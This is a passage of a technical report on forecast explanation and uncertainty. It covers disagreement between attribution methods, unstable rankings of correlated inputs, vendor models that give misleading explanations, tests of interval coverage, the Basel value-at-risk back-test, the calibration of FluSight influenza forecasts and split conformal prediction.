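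For a numerical forecast, the corrected scores omit much of the information a policymaker wants. The analyst has to set a tolerance for changes in the forecast, because almost any change in an input moves it slightly. An example is the toy formula 2 + 0.5w + 0.2e + 0.1we at w = 2 and e = 3, where wages (w) can vary between 0 and 2 and energy (e) between 0 and 3.

| Tolerance, in points of inflation | Score for wages | Score for energy |
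|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From 1.2 to just under 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| From 1.6 to just under 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a tolerance of 1.4 points, wages get all the credit because knowing them is enough to determine the forecast to within that margin. At 1 point or 2 points, the inputs get equal scores. Wages raised the forecast by 1.3 points and energy raised it by 0.9, but none of the scores shows the size or direction of these effects.

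Checking a guarantee over every possible input is also impractical for a complex model, so the software checks it over a sample of cases. If the sample is only the past data, exact values of wage growth or energy prices may never repeat. Fixing any one input then leaves only the current case, so every input appears to guarantee the forecast and gets the same score. An analyst would have to round the data first, and the result would depend on the rounding.

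### Methods that rank inputs differently

Two attribution methods applied to the same forecast often rank its inputs differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

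The interviewees judged disagreement by whether the methods picked the same top five to ten inputs, put them in the same order and gave them the same signs. All but one said the sizes of the attributions were not comparable across methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and used them to compare six methods on four datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data.

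In a separate survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Attribution methods can still disagree about which inputs matter most. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, compared SHAP with LIME, which runs the model on slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple linear model to the results. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the input LIME ranked first, whether the borrower owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation on the eight shared inputs was 0.43, which means the methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs. With only eight inputs, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

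Some conflicts are harmless, because LIME comes close to measuring local sensitivity, which can rank inputs differently from an attribution. In the toy model at w = 1 and e = 4, energy has a larger Shapley value than wages (1.0 points against 0.7), but a linear model fitted closely around that point would give wages the larger slope (about 0.9 against 0.3).

Sarpong and Commey argue on these grounds that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, and that choosing a method means choosing its assumptions. This applies in many cases, but two programs that compute Shapley values with the same reference and the same treatment of correlations should give the same answer, apart from sampling error. If they do not, at least one has a fault. A team that finds a conflict should therefore match the settings first, then investigate any remaining difference.

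Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. This would make reports more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about a model. The agreement also applies only to the new model, so a bank would have to check the new model's forecasts again and could not use the agreement to settle a dispute about the old model.

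### Equally accurate models that use different inputs

Retraining a model can reverse the ranking of its inputs even when the attribution method stays the same. Suppose again that energy prices have always been 1.5 times excess wage growth, so that the models 2 + 1.1w and 2 + 0.73e have made nearly the same forecasts. If energy prices then return to normal while excess wage growth stays at 2, the first model forecasts 4.2% and the second 2%.

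A central bank using the first model could truthfully report that wages account for the whole 2.2-point rise in its forecast, but it would have no basis for saying that wages were driving inflation. The problem also arises with real inflation data, where Montes-Galdón's two networks differed on money and credit.

Caraker and colleagues proved that when inputs are correlated and play the same role, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable one does not change when the model is retrained, and a complete one puts every pair of inputs in order. (Completeness has a different meaning in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems.) Equally good models can rank such inputs in opposite orders. A stable and complete ranking puts them in the same order for both models, so it must contradict one of them. A computer has checked the proof.

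The ranking is less stable for some types of model than for others. In gradient boosting, the first tree uses one of two similar inputs and captures most of the information they share, so later trees gain less from using the other. In Caraker and colleagues' simplified account, the favoured input receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much, and a new random seed can change which input is favoured. Random forests divide attribution more evenly because their trees are trained independently.

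In a survey of 77 public datasets, the ranking of inputs by importance was unstable in 68%. The survey measured each input's average importance across many cases, not how often the explanation of a single forecast would change. Unstable rankings can still affect individuals. A lender that retrains its model might cite income as the main reason for refusing one group of applicants and debt-to-income ratio for the next, even if neither the data nor the lending policy has changed.

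Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% in their tests. Inputs that play the same role are then tied. The number of models needed is about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average gap between two inputs' attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If Δ is 0.1 points and σ is 0.5 points, the team needs 68 models.

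The average attribution across the 25 models does not describe any one of them, so a bank that deploys a single model cannot use it to explain that model's forecasts. The bank could instead deploy the average of all 25 forecasts. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging the models' signed Shapley values would then give the exact Shapley values of the deployed forecast, provided the calculation uses the same reference and handles correlated inputs the same way for every model.

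A model can also rely on an input that has no connection with the outcome. Suppose a business survey equals true price pressure plus a seasonal distortion, and a second input records only the distortion. The best inflation forecast subtracts the distortion from the survey. An attribution that is faithful to the model will give the distortion a large share, even though it is unrelated to inflation. An analyst can spot such an input by checking whether it predicts the outcome on its own. If it does not, its share reflects how the model cleans its data, and it should not be listed as an economic driver.

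### When an input mattered and which input it was

An explanation of a time-series forecast has to identify both an input and a date. In 2020, Ismail and colleagues tested saliency methods on artificial series where the important inputs and dates were known. These methods score each input by how strongly the model's output reacts to it. According to a summary by Zhao and colleagues, the methods could not reliably identify important inputs over time because they did not keep inputs and dates separate.

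Attributions for recurrent networks can highlight inputs that did not affect the forecast, partly because these networks read one day at a time and combine each day's inputs into an internal state. The forecast's sensitivity to an input is its sensitivity to that day's state multiplied by the input's effect on the state. If the state on one Tuesday matters a lot, every input from that Tuesday can get a high score. A merchant might see the price, the weather and the promotion all highlighted when only the promotion affected the forecast.

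Later work suggested using different attribution methods for different questions. According to García-García and colleagues, a 2022 study of recurrent networks on financial series found integrated gradients better at showing when something important happened, and permutation importance better at showing which variable was responsible. An analyst who wants to know both would need both methods.

Other recent methods besides GroupSegment-SHAP also did poorly in the 2026 test by Zhao and colleagues, in which the two planted inputs were centred on steps 9 and 17. Shapley values for whole inputs identified the right inputs but could not show when they mattered. WindowSHAP, which scores blocks of time, did not separate the inputs. Methods that score each input at each step did much better, including some that do not use Shapley values. PAX-TS, for example, placed the two centres at 9.4 and 15.2.

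So the confusion persists in forecasting when a method groups its inputs too coarsely, and finer scoring largely removes it in artificial data. The signals planted in that data were independent from one step to the next, so each step carried information that its neighbours did not. Real series are harder to attribute because neighbouring values can be nearly the same. A model could use either this month's unemployment rate or last month's, for example, so a sharp peak at one lag may reflect the same chance in training that decides between two correlated inputs.

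Zhao and colleagues' results for daily exchange rates support the same conclusion. A recurrent network and a transformer (a network that compares all the dates in its window with one another) had similar errors, and both relied most on past values of the rate they were forecasting. But the average date of influence was almost three days more recent for the recurrent network. Sampling error was unusually large for the transformer and may account for part of this gap. Most profiles in the study were also nearly flat, so their average dates are not very informative.

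García-García and colleagues warn that LIME may explain consecutive forecasts very differently even if the model is stable, because it adds random noise to past data and so produces histories that could not have happened. A variant called TS-MULE alters whole segments of the series instead. A team can check for this problem by explaining several consecutive forecasts from an unchanged model. If the attributions change noticeably while the inputs and forecasts barely change, the attribution method is probably at fault.

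### Models built to give innocuous explanations

A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues include this among the known limits of explanation tools, citing a 2020 study in which researchers manipulated black-box models to produce misleading explanations. For instance, a lender's model could discriminate by neighbourhood while its attributions pointed to income and credit history.

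Some attribution methods run the model on artificial combinations of inputs. If the model behaves differently on those combinations than on real applicants, the attribution describes behaviour that no applicant encounters, and an ordinary accuracy test on real cases will not detect the problem.

A vendor may be able to change the ranking without altering the model, by choosing a different reference input. In the toy forecast, a vendor that wanted to play down wages could measure from last quarter instead of from normal conditions, without saying anything false. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research from 2022 which concluded that explanation tools do not work well between parties with opposing interests, because the tools leave so much open to choice.

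A bank should treat a vendor's attribution charts as the vendor's claims and compute its own attributions, choosing the method, reference cases and test cases itself. It can change one input at a time in real cases, using values from similar real cases, and mix these tests with ordinary requests so that the vendor's system cannot easily detect them. If methods that break the correlations between inputs give sharply different attributions from methods that preserve them, the bank should investigate, although correlated inputs can produce the same gap without any deception by the vendor.

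Some vendors will not allow this much access. The 2011 US guidance, since withdrawn, suggested that banks in this position rely more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking against other models. Benchmarking does not depend on the explanation. If a vendor's model rejects far more applicants from one neighbourhood than an equally accurate simple model does, the bank has grounds for questioning the vendor, whatever the chart shows.

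### Whether to stop using attributions

Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. They reject the defence that the tool is widely used and has led to discoveries, arguing that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They also doubt that expert review can validate the results, because experts cannot reliably judge explanations of complex models. Rudin's case for interpretable models leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning.

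A method's popularity does not justify its use, but the alternatives also have gaps. The corrected scores do not give a contribution in percentage points. Each direct test addresses only one question, and the results do not add up to the change in the forecast. Correlated inputs are a problem for linear models too. In Caraker and colleagues' analysis, the most extreme case is the lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Given two nearly identical inputs, it can use one and drop the other, and a new sample can reverse the choice.

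It is better to use attributions only for the tasks they can do and to require a test before anyone acts on them. They can divide the change in one model's forecast between two dates into contributions from each input that sum to the total change. They can also point to an input the model should not be using, which the team can confirm by changing that input. To say what would happen if wages rose, the team should run the model with higher wages. A lender should check any reason it gives an applicant by changing that input and seeing whether the decision changes. An attribution from a single model cannot support a claim about what drives inflation.

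More evidence from economic forecasting would strengthen this position. Most of the recent tests of these failures used classifiers, and Zhao and colleagues' forecasting tests used artificial data, weather, electrical equipment and exchange rates. A central bank with 20 years of monthly data has far fewer observations and many more overlapping indicators than these tests did, so equally accurate models can differ more in their attributions. The bank should expect its attributions to be less stable than those in the published tests until it retrains its own models and finds otherwise.

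## Measuring whether stated ranges hold

Anyone can check a stated range once the outcome is known, whereas there is no known correct attribution for a real forecast. A single outcome proves little, since even a perfectly calibrated 90% interval misses one time in ten. An institution therefore needs a record of many past ranges and their outcomes.

The record should contain the ranges staff issued at the time. If an analyst reruns today's model on past dates, its ranges will probably look more reliable than they are, because the developers knew those outcomes when they chose the model. Staff also have to decide which published figure counts as the outcome, because a first estimate and a revised one can fall on different sides of a range's limit.

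### Coverage by horizon and by period

The simplest check is to compare coverage with the stated level. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasts, uses the common terms "overconfident" for a forecaster whose coverage is below the stated level and "underconfident" for one whose coverage is above it.

An overall coverage figure can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a central bank's 90% intervals contain 98% of outcomes one quarter ahead and 82% of outcomes eight quarters ahead. With equal numbers of forecasts at each horizon, overall coverage is 90%, even though the bank is underconfident one quarter ahead and overconfident eight quarters ahead. The same can happen with calm and turbulent years, so analysts should measure coverage separately for each horizon and period.

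Evaluators should also count misses above and below the interval separately. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so about half the misses should fall on each side. If 10 of 100 outcomes miss and all 10 fall above the interval, coverage is exactly 90% but the upper limit is too low.

Ranges that are too wide can also lead to poor decisions. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), 95% intervals for Covid-19 and influenza up to 28 days ahead contained between 97.7% and 99.6% of outcomes. The paper describes the model as overly conservative. A hospital that planned for the upper limit would keep more beds free than it needed.

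### Where outcomes fall in the forecast distribution

Coverage uses only the two ends of an interval. With a density forecast, analysts can check the whole distribution using the probability integral transform (PIT):

PIT = F(y)

The probability integral transform (PIT) is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome y. If the forecast for inflation was a bell curve with a mean of 2.4% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and inflation was 3.0%, the PIT is 0.88. For calibrated forecasts, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram with ten bars has about 10% of outcomes in each bar.

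The shape of an uneven histogram indicates what is wrong with the forecasts. The table gives the expected share of outcomes in selected bars when forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves.

| Forecasts | Lowest bar | Each of the two middle bars | Highest bar | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation a third too small | 20% | 7% | 20% | U |
| Standard deviation 50% too large | 3% | 15% | 3% | Hump |
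| Centre half a standard deviation too low | 4% | 9% | 22% | Rising slope |

A U shape indicates overconfidence, because too many outcomes land in the extremes of their forecast distributions. A slope means the forecasts are biased, and if it rises to the right, outcomes were usually higher than the forecaster expected.

The climatological forecaster, who always states the long-run distribution, also produces a flat histogram, so a flat histogram does not show that forecasts are useful. Errors in different periods can also cancel out, so analysts should draw separate histograms for calm and turbulent periods if they have enough data. With only 40 forecasts and ten bars, each bar should hold four outcomes but will often hold two or seven by chance, so four or five wider bars are safer.

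### Testing the number and timing of misses

The economist Paul Kupiec published the standard test for the number of misses in 1995. If x of n intervals miss and the stated miss rate is p, the statistic is

LR = 2 × [ x ln((x/n)/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p)) ]

The likelihood-ratio statistic for coverage is zero when the observed miss rate equals the stated one and grows as the two rates move apart. A value above 3.84 means rejecting the stated coverage at the 5% level. For 40 intervals with a stated coverage of 90%, eight misses give 3.55, which passes, and nine give 5.33, which fails.

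Kupiec's test does not use the timing of the misses. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks whether a miss is more likely straight after another miss. The analyst estimates one miss rate for periods that follow a miss and another for periods that follow a hit, then uses both rates to calculate the probability of the observed sequence (L<sub>1</sub>). The analyst repeats the calculation with a single rate for all periods (L<sub>0</sub>). The statistic is 2 ln(L<sub>1</sub>/L<sub>0</sub>), again with a cut-off of 3.84.

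If 40 quarterly intervals at 90% include four misses, exactly the number expected, Kupiec's statistic is zero, a perfect result. If the misses are scattered, Christoffersen's statistic is about 0.9, and the record passes that test too. If they fall in four successive quarters in the middle of the record, the statistic is 12.2, and the record fails. A central bank with the second record would have had reliable ranges for nine years and then missed every quarter for a year, probably during an inflation surge.

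Misses tend to cluster when volatility changes but the width of the interval does not. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of daily stock returns, where panic days tend to follow panic days. A range based on errors from a calm period is too narrow for a panic, even if the point forecast is still right on average.

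*Factor Model Analysis of Margin Backtesting for CCPs* (Kumanduri and Karimi, 2026) reports that clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, typically use Kupiec, Christoffersen and PIT tests to check that the margin they collect covers losses 99% of the time.

Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring periods, so it can fail to detect misses that come every second quarter. It also gives false alarms when forecasts overlap. If a bank forecasts annual inflation every quarter, one unexpected jump in energy prices can push four successive outcomes out of range, even if the intervals are well calibrated. The test is suitable only for forecasts that do not overlap.

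### How little 40 forecasts prove

Forty quarterly forecasts take ten years to collect. If their 90% intervals are correct and the outcomes are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with an average of four. The chance of no misses is 1.5%, as is the chance of nine or more. Anything from one to eight misses, or observed coverage between 80% and 97.5%, therefore passes a test at the 5% level.

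Suppose the true coverage is only 80%, so that the intervals miss twice as often as the bank claims. The number of misses over ten years then averages eight, and the model has a 59% chance of passing the test with between one and eight misses. It would take about 140 quarterly forecasts, or 35 years of data, to bring that chance below 10%.

Overlapping forecasts contain even less information. If the bank forecasts four quarters ahead, keeping every fourth forecast removes the overlap but leaves only ten of the 40. The test then allows up to three misses, so a model with true coverage of 80% passes 88% of the time, and one with true coverage of 70% still passes 65% of the time. Using all 40 forecasts recovers some information, but the binomial cut-offs no longer apply.

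Daily data can have the same problem. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) reports that 95% intervals for infections covered 92.9% of outcomes among people aged 25 to 44 and 78.6% among those over 65. Each percentage is based on only 14 days, so the difference is between one miss and three, and the paper advises caution for this reason. All 14 days also come from a single forecast, issued on 17 July 2022. If that forecast started too low, the intervals would miss on several days together.

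A bank with a short record can still learn something by pooling similar series, such as the components of consumer prices, or by checking 50% intervals as well as 90% ones. It should publish the number of misses and forecasts next to the coverage, because "three misses in ten separate years" gives readers a better idea of the evidence than "70% coverage".

### Why coverage alone is not enough

A forecaster can reach any coverage target without knowing anything about the outcome. To get 90% coverage, they can give an interval from −1,000% to 1,000% for nine quarters out of ten and, for the tenth, an interval so narrow that it will almost certainly miss.

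Reporting the average width as well exposes that trick, but not subtler ones. Suppose half of all quarters are calm, with a forecast-error standard deviation of 0.5 points, and half are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 2. An honest forecaster gives 90% intervals in both. A forecaster who wants to appear more precise gives 99% intervals in calm quarters, where the higher coverage adds little width, and 81% intervals in turbulent ones.

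| | Honest | Gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in calm quarters | 90% | 99% |
| Coverage in turbulent quarters | 90% | 81% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Average width, in points | 4.11 | 3.91 |
| Average interval score (lower is better) | 5.16 | 5.70 |

The gamed intervals have the same coverage and are narrower on average, but they are worse when the bank most needs them. The last row uses a scoring rule, a formula that combines the forecast and the outcome into one number. A rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misstating what they believe.

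### Three scoring rules

The pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, and an outcome y, it is

τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For the grocer, who loses €3 on each missed sale and €1 on each unsold unit, the pinball loss at the 75% quantile is a quarter of the cost in euros. If the grocer orders 113 units and customers want 133, the pinball loss is 0.75 × 20 = 15 and the missed sales cost €60. If customers want only 93, the pinball loss is 0.25 × 20 = 5 and the unsold units cost €20. A retailer can therefore choose between two forecasts by comparing their average pinball losses at the quantile it uses to set its orders.

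The interval score applies to a whole interval from l to u with a stated miss rate of α:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

A forecaster gives a 90% interval for inflation of 1.6% to 3.2%. If inflation is 3.0%, the score is the interval's width, 1.6. If inflation is 3.6%, it falls 0.4 percentage points outside the interval. With α = 0.1, each percentage point outside adds 20 to the score, so the score is 1.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 9.6. A wider interval, from 1.2% to 3.8%, would have scored 2.6 in both cases. The extra width adds 1 to the score every time, so it lowers the average score only if such misses are common enough.

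The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a full density forecast:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

The term 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise, so the score measures how far the forecast distribution is from one that puts all its probability on the outcome. The score equals twice the average pinball loss across all quantile levels. For the bell-curve forecast with a mean of 2.4% and a standard deviation of 0.5, an outcome of 3.0% gives a CRPS of 0.37 points. For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 2.4% would score 0.6 points here.

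The CRPS can distinguish between forecasters with the same coverage. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one.

Epidemic forecasters usually publish a set of quantiles instead of a full density and evaluate them with the weighted interval score, which combines the interval scores at several levels. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes this score as an approximation of the CRPS. The score can be split into three parts, which measure the width of the intervals and the penalties for outcomes above and below them, so analysts can see why a forecast scored badly.

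None of these scores has a pass mark. They are in the units of the outcome, so a CRPS of 0.4 may be good for an inflation forecast in a crisis but poor in a calm year. Analysts have to compare forecasters on the same outcomes, and can use the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether the difference in scores might be due to chance.

A good average score can also hide poor coverage in part of the data. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) compared ways of building intervals on 48 economic and financial series. The method with the narrowest intervals fell short of its stated coverage on 20 of the series, and on one it covered only 75% of outcomes. Oancea therefore reports coverage for each series alongside the interval score.

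### The Basel back-test

Banking supervisors enforce a coverage test with fixed penalties. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own model to set capital for its trading book must state a value-at-risk every day, which is the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank then counts the exceptions, which are the days in the past 250 when its loss exceeded that day's value-at-risk. A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions.

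Zero to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (yellow in older versions of the rule), and ten or more in the red. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error probabilities behind these limits. The table below is derived from those probabilities and assumes that the days are independent.

| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
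|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model that misses twice as often as it should remains in the green zone in 44% of years. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off could keep both kinds of error low, so it included an amber zone, where a bank can present further evidence about its model.

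The same method gives limits for other records. Amber starts at the smallest number of misses for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and red starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 40 independent quarterly forecasts at 90%, amber would start at seven misses and red at 12. A correct model would then leave the green zone 10% of the time, and a model with true coverage of 80% would stay in it 29% of the time. This lower cut-off catches more overconfident models than the 5% test does, but it never flags intervals that are too wide.

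Exceptions raise a bank's capital requirement. The multiplier on the modelled requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, which allows up to four exceptions. It rises to 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 in the red zone, which starts at ten and where the supervisor may also ban the model. The Committee chose the increases to bring a model roughly back to the 99% standard. Separately, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, must use the standardised method. Days with missing data count as exceptions, so a bank cannot avoid an exception by failing to report a loss.

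Counting exceptions ignores their size. A loss 1% above the value-at-risk counts the same as one five times as large, but the interval score would penalise the larger loss far more heavily. The test also ignores timing, and because exceptions cluster in market stress, the multiplier tends to rise just when capital is scarce. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Understanding Margin Model Performance* similarly criticises clearing houses that automatically demand extra margin after three breaches in a year. By the Basel Committee's figures, a correct 99% model has three or more breaches in 46% of years, so many of those demands would be due to chance.

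Only some jurisdictions apply the latest version of the rule, which is part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), an overhaul of the capital rules for market risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan already apply the new standards. The EU will apply them from 1 January 2027, and the Commission has proposed relief until the end of 2029. During that period, a companion test, which checks whether a desk's risk model produces the same profits and losses as its pricing systems, would not affect capital requirements. The UK expects to introduce the internal-model part in 2028.

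In March 2026, US agencies published a new proposal without a start date. Under it, a desk that failed the back-test would lose the use of its internal model as soon as the agencies finished their quarterly review, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher. Until a new rule takes effect, US banks follow the older one in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The older rule uses the same 250 days and the same cut-offs, with multipliers from 3.00 to 4.00.

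Few banks in Europe may end up taking the test. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reports that the temporary relief has done little to encourage banks there to use internal models. The Commission was still working on permanent reforms in early December, according to Wilkes (2026) in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

### Coverage of US influenza forecasts

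The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has one of the best public records of forecasts made for policy. Every week in the influenza season, about 30 academic and industry teams send it forecasts of hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. Each forecast in 2024–25 consisted of 23 quantiles. The CDC takes the median of the teams' figures to produce a combined forecast, the FluSight ensemble.

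The most recent evaluation, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, April 2026), compares the ensemble's intervals with admissions over three seasons.

| Season | National, 50% intervals | National, 95% intervals | States, 50% intervals | States, 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
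| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

The 95% intervals were too narrow in every season. In 2022–23, outcomes fell outside them almost four times as often as the stated 5%, and in the next two seasons nearly twice as often. The 50% intervals were not too narrow, and in 2024–25 they were too wide, containing 70% of national outcomes. A planner who checked only the 50% intervals that season would have thought the ensemble too cautious.

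The national figures are based on little data. The 2022–23 figure comes from 14 weekly rounds, and many forecasts in neighbouring rounds covered the same weeks. The state figures come from many more forecasts, but one wave of influenza can push admissions outside the forecast ranges in dozens of states at once.

Coverage was worst when admissions changed quickly. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports the share of states and territories whose admissions fell inside their 95% intervals each week. The lowest weekly share in 2022–23 was 29% for forecasts made one week ahead and 15% for those made four weeks ahead. In other weeks it reached 100%. A hospital deciding whether to call in extra staff needs the range most during a surge, when the season's average coverage of 81% would have given it far too much confidence.

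Even so, the ensemble did much better than a simple baseline that starts from last week's admissions and adds a range based on past weekly changes. Its national weighted interval score was 26% to 44% lower. Frutos and colleagues also tested six versions that gave more weight to teams with good recent scores. In 2022–23, one of them scored 3% better than the ordinary ensemble at the national level, although its 95% intervals contained the actual value slightly less often (78.8% of the time, against 80.8%). No version beat the ordinary ensemble consistently over the three seasons, and Frutos and colleagues suggest that the unweighted median may remain the best choice until one does.

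## Building and correcting forecast ranges

A forecaster whose 90% forecast ranges contain only 80% of outcomes can rebuild the model or use past errors to correct the ranges. It helps to know first how the model produced them, because each kind of model leaves out a different source of error.

### Ranges from the model itself

Quantile regression fits a separate model to each end of the range. For a 90% interval, the ends are the 5% and 95% quantiles, and the analyst fits each model by minimising the pinball loss at that level. The models can be linear equations, neural networks or tree ensembles. The range is wider where past outcomes with similar inputs varied more, so a grocer might get a wider range for a promotion week than for an ordinary one.

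A range built from fitted quantiles does not allow for errors in those quantiles. In 40 quarters of data, only about two outcomes should fall below the 5% quantile, so one unusual quarter can move the estimate a long way. A flexible model can also follow its training data too closely, which leaves the range too narrow for new data. Romano, Patterson and Candès found in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) that ranges from neural networks can contain far fewer outcomes than stated, while those from quantile regression forests are often too wide.

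A quantile regression forest keeps every past outcome in each of a tree's final groups, called leaves, whereas an ordinary random forest keeps only their average. It treats the weights on past quarters as probabilities. In the earlier two-tree example, where an ordinary forest forecast 9.5%, it gives a 25% chance of 4%, a 25% chance of 10% and a 50% chance of 12%. The analyst can read any quantile from this distribution. Lenza and colleagues' forest for euro area inflation has 500 trees, with at least ten past outcomes in every leaf.

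These raw quantiles cannot lie outside the range of past outcomes. If inflation never exceeded 5% in the training data, even the 99% quantile is at most 5%. Lenza and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the quantiles, which gives some probability to outcomes outside that range, but the curve's shape still depends on the past outcomes. The method also makes no allowance for errors in how the forest groups quarters. If the trees match the current quarter with the wrong past quarters, the forecast range will be in the wrong place.

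A third approach is to train several neural networks separately, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data, and use the spread of their forecasts to set the range. The spread shows how much the forecast depends on chance in training, but it leaves out the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which can be much larger. Suppose the networks' forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, while inflation varies around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. A 90% range based on the spread alone would contain only about 26% of outcomes.

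Each network can also estimate how unpredictable the outcome is, expressed as a variance. The analyst then adds the average of these variances to the variance of the forecasts, which here gives 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, or a standard deviation of 0.51 points. This total still leaves out any error the networks share. Because they are trained on the same history and usually the same inputs, their forecasts can be close together and all be wrong. In the study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, every model's inflation forecast for the third quarter of 2020 was too low. Training more networks would measure the spread of their forecasts more precisely but would not reveal a shared error, so only a comparison with outcomes can show whether the range is calibrated.

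### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the range from a model's past errors and works with any forecasting model. In the split version, the analyst fits the model on one part of the data and records its errors on another part, called the calibration set. For n errors and a stated miss rate of α, the half-width of the range is the k-th smallest error, ignoring signs, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

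With 19 errors and a 90% interval, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the three largest errors are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points. The 18th smallest is 0.9, so a forecast of 4.2% gets a range from 3.3% to 5.1%.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 20. It falls outside the range only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds even if the errors do not follow a bell curve or the model is poor, although a poor model has larger errors and therefore a wider range.

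A short record of past errors limits the coverage levels an analyst can state. A 90% range needs at least nine past errors, a 95% range needs 19 and a 99% range needs 99. With fewer errors, k is larger than n and the range has no finite bounds.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have had. The errors in any one set of 19 may be unusually small or large. If the errors are independent, a range built from 19 of them has about an 8% chance of having true coverage below 80%. With 199 errors, that chance is negligible.

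The guarantee also holds only on average across easy and hard cases. Suppose, as before, that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points in calm quarters and 2 points in turbulent ones, and that both kinds of quarter are equally common. With a long record, the split method gives a range of about 2.6 points either side of the forecast in every quarter. This range covers practically all outcomes in calm quarters and 80% in turbulent ones. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) cites a proof that no conformal method can in general guarantee exact coverage for each set of inputs.

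### Why inflation surges break the guarantee

Exchangeability means that shuffling the dates of the forecast errors would make no difference. An inflation surge violates this because the errors become larger, mostly have the same sign and occur in consecutive periods. A range built from the errors of the 2010s would treat those of 2021 and 2022 as random draws from a decade of low and stable inflation.

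Adding an earlier surge to the record helps only if it contributes enough errors. The 18th smallest of the 19 errors sets the 90% range, so if only one quarter is a surge, the size of its error, which is the largest, doesn't affect the range. If two quarters are surges, the 18th smallest error is the smaller of the two surge errors. The range then abruptly becomes wide enough for a surge, and it is that wide in calm quarters too.

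Neighbouring errors tend to be similar even in stable times, but this is a milder problem. Stocker and colleagues show that it reduces the split method's coverage only slightly if the series is stable and each period's influence fades quickly. A lasting change in the series lowers coverage more. In one of their simulations, the series average rose by one standard deviation of the noise just after the calibration period, and coverage fell from the intended 90% to about 84%.

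### Correcting a range that already varies

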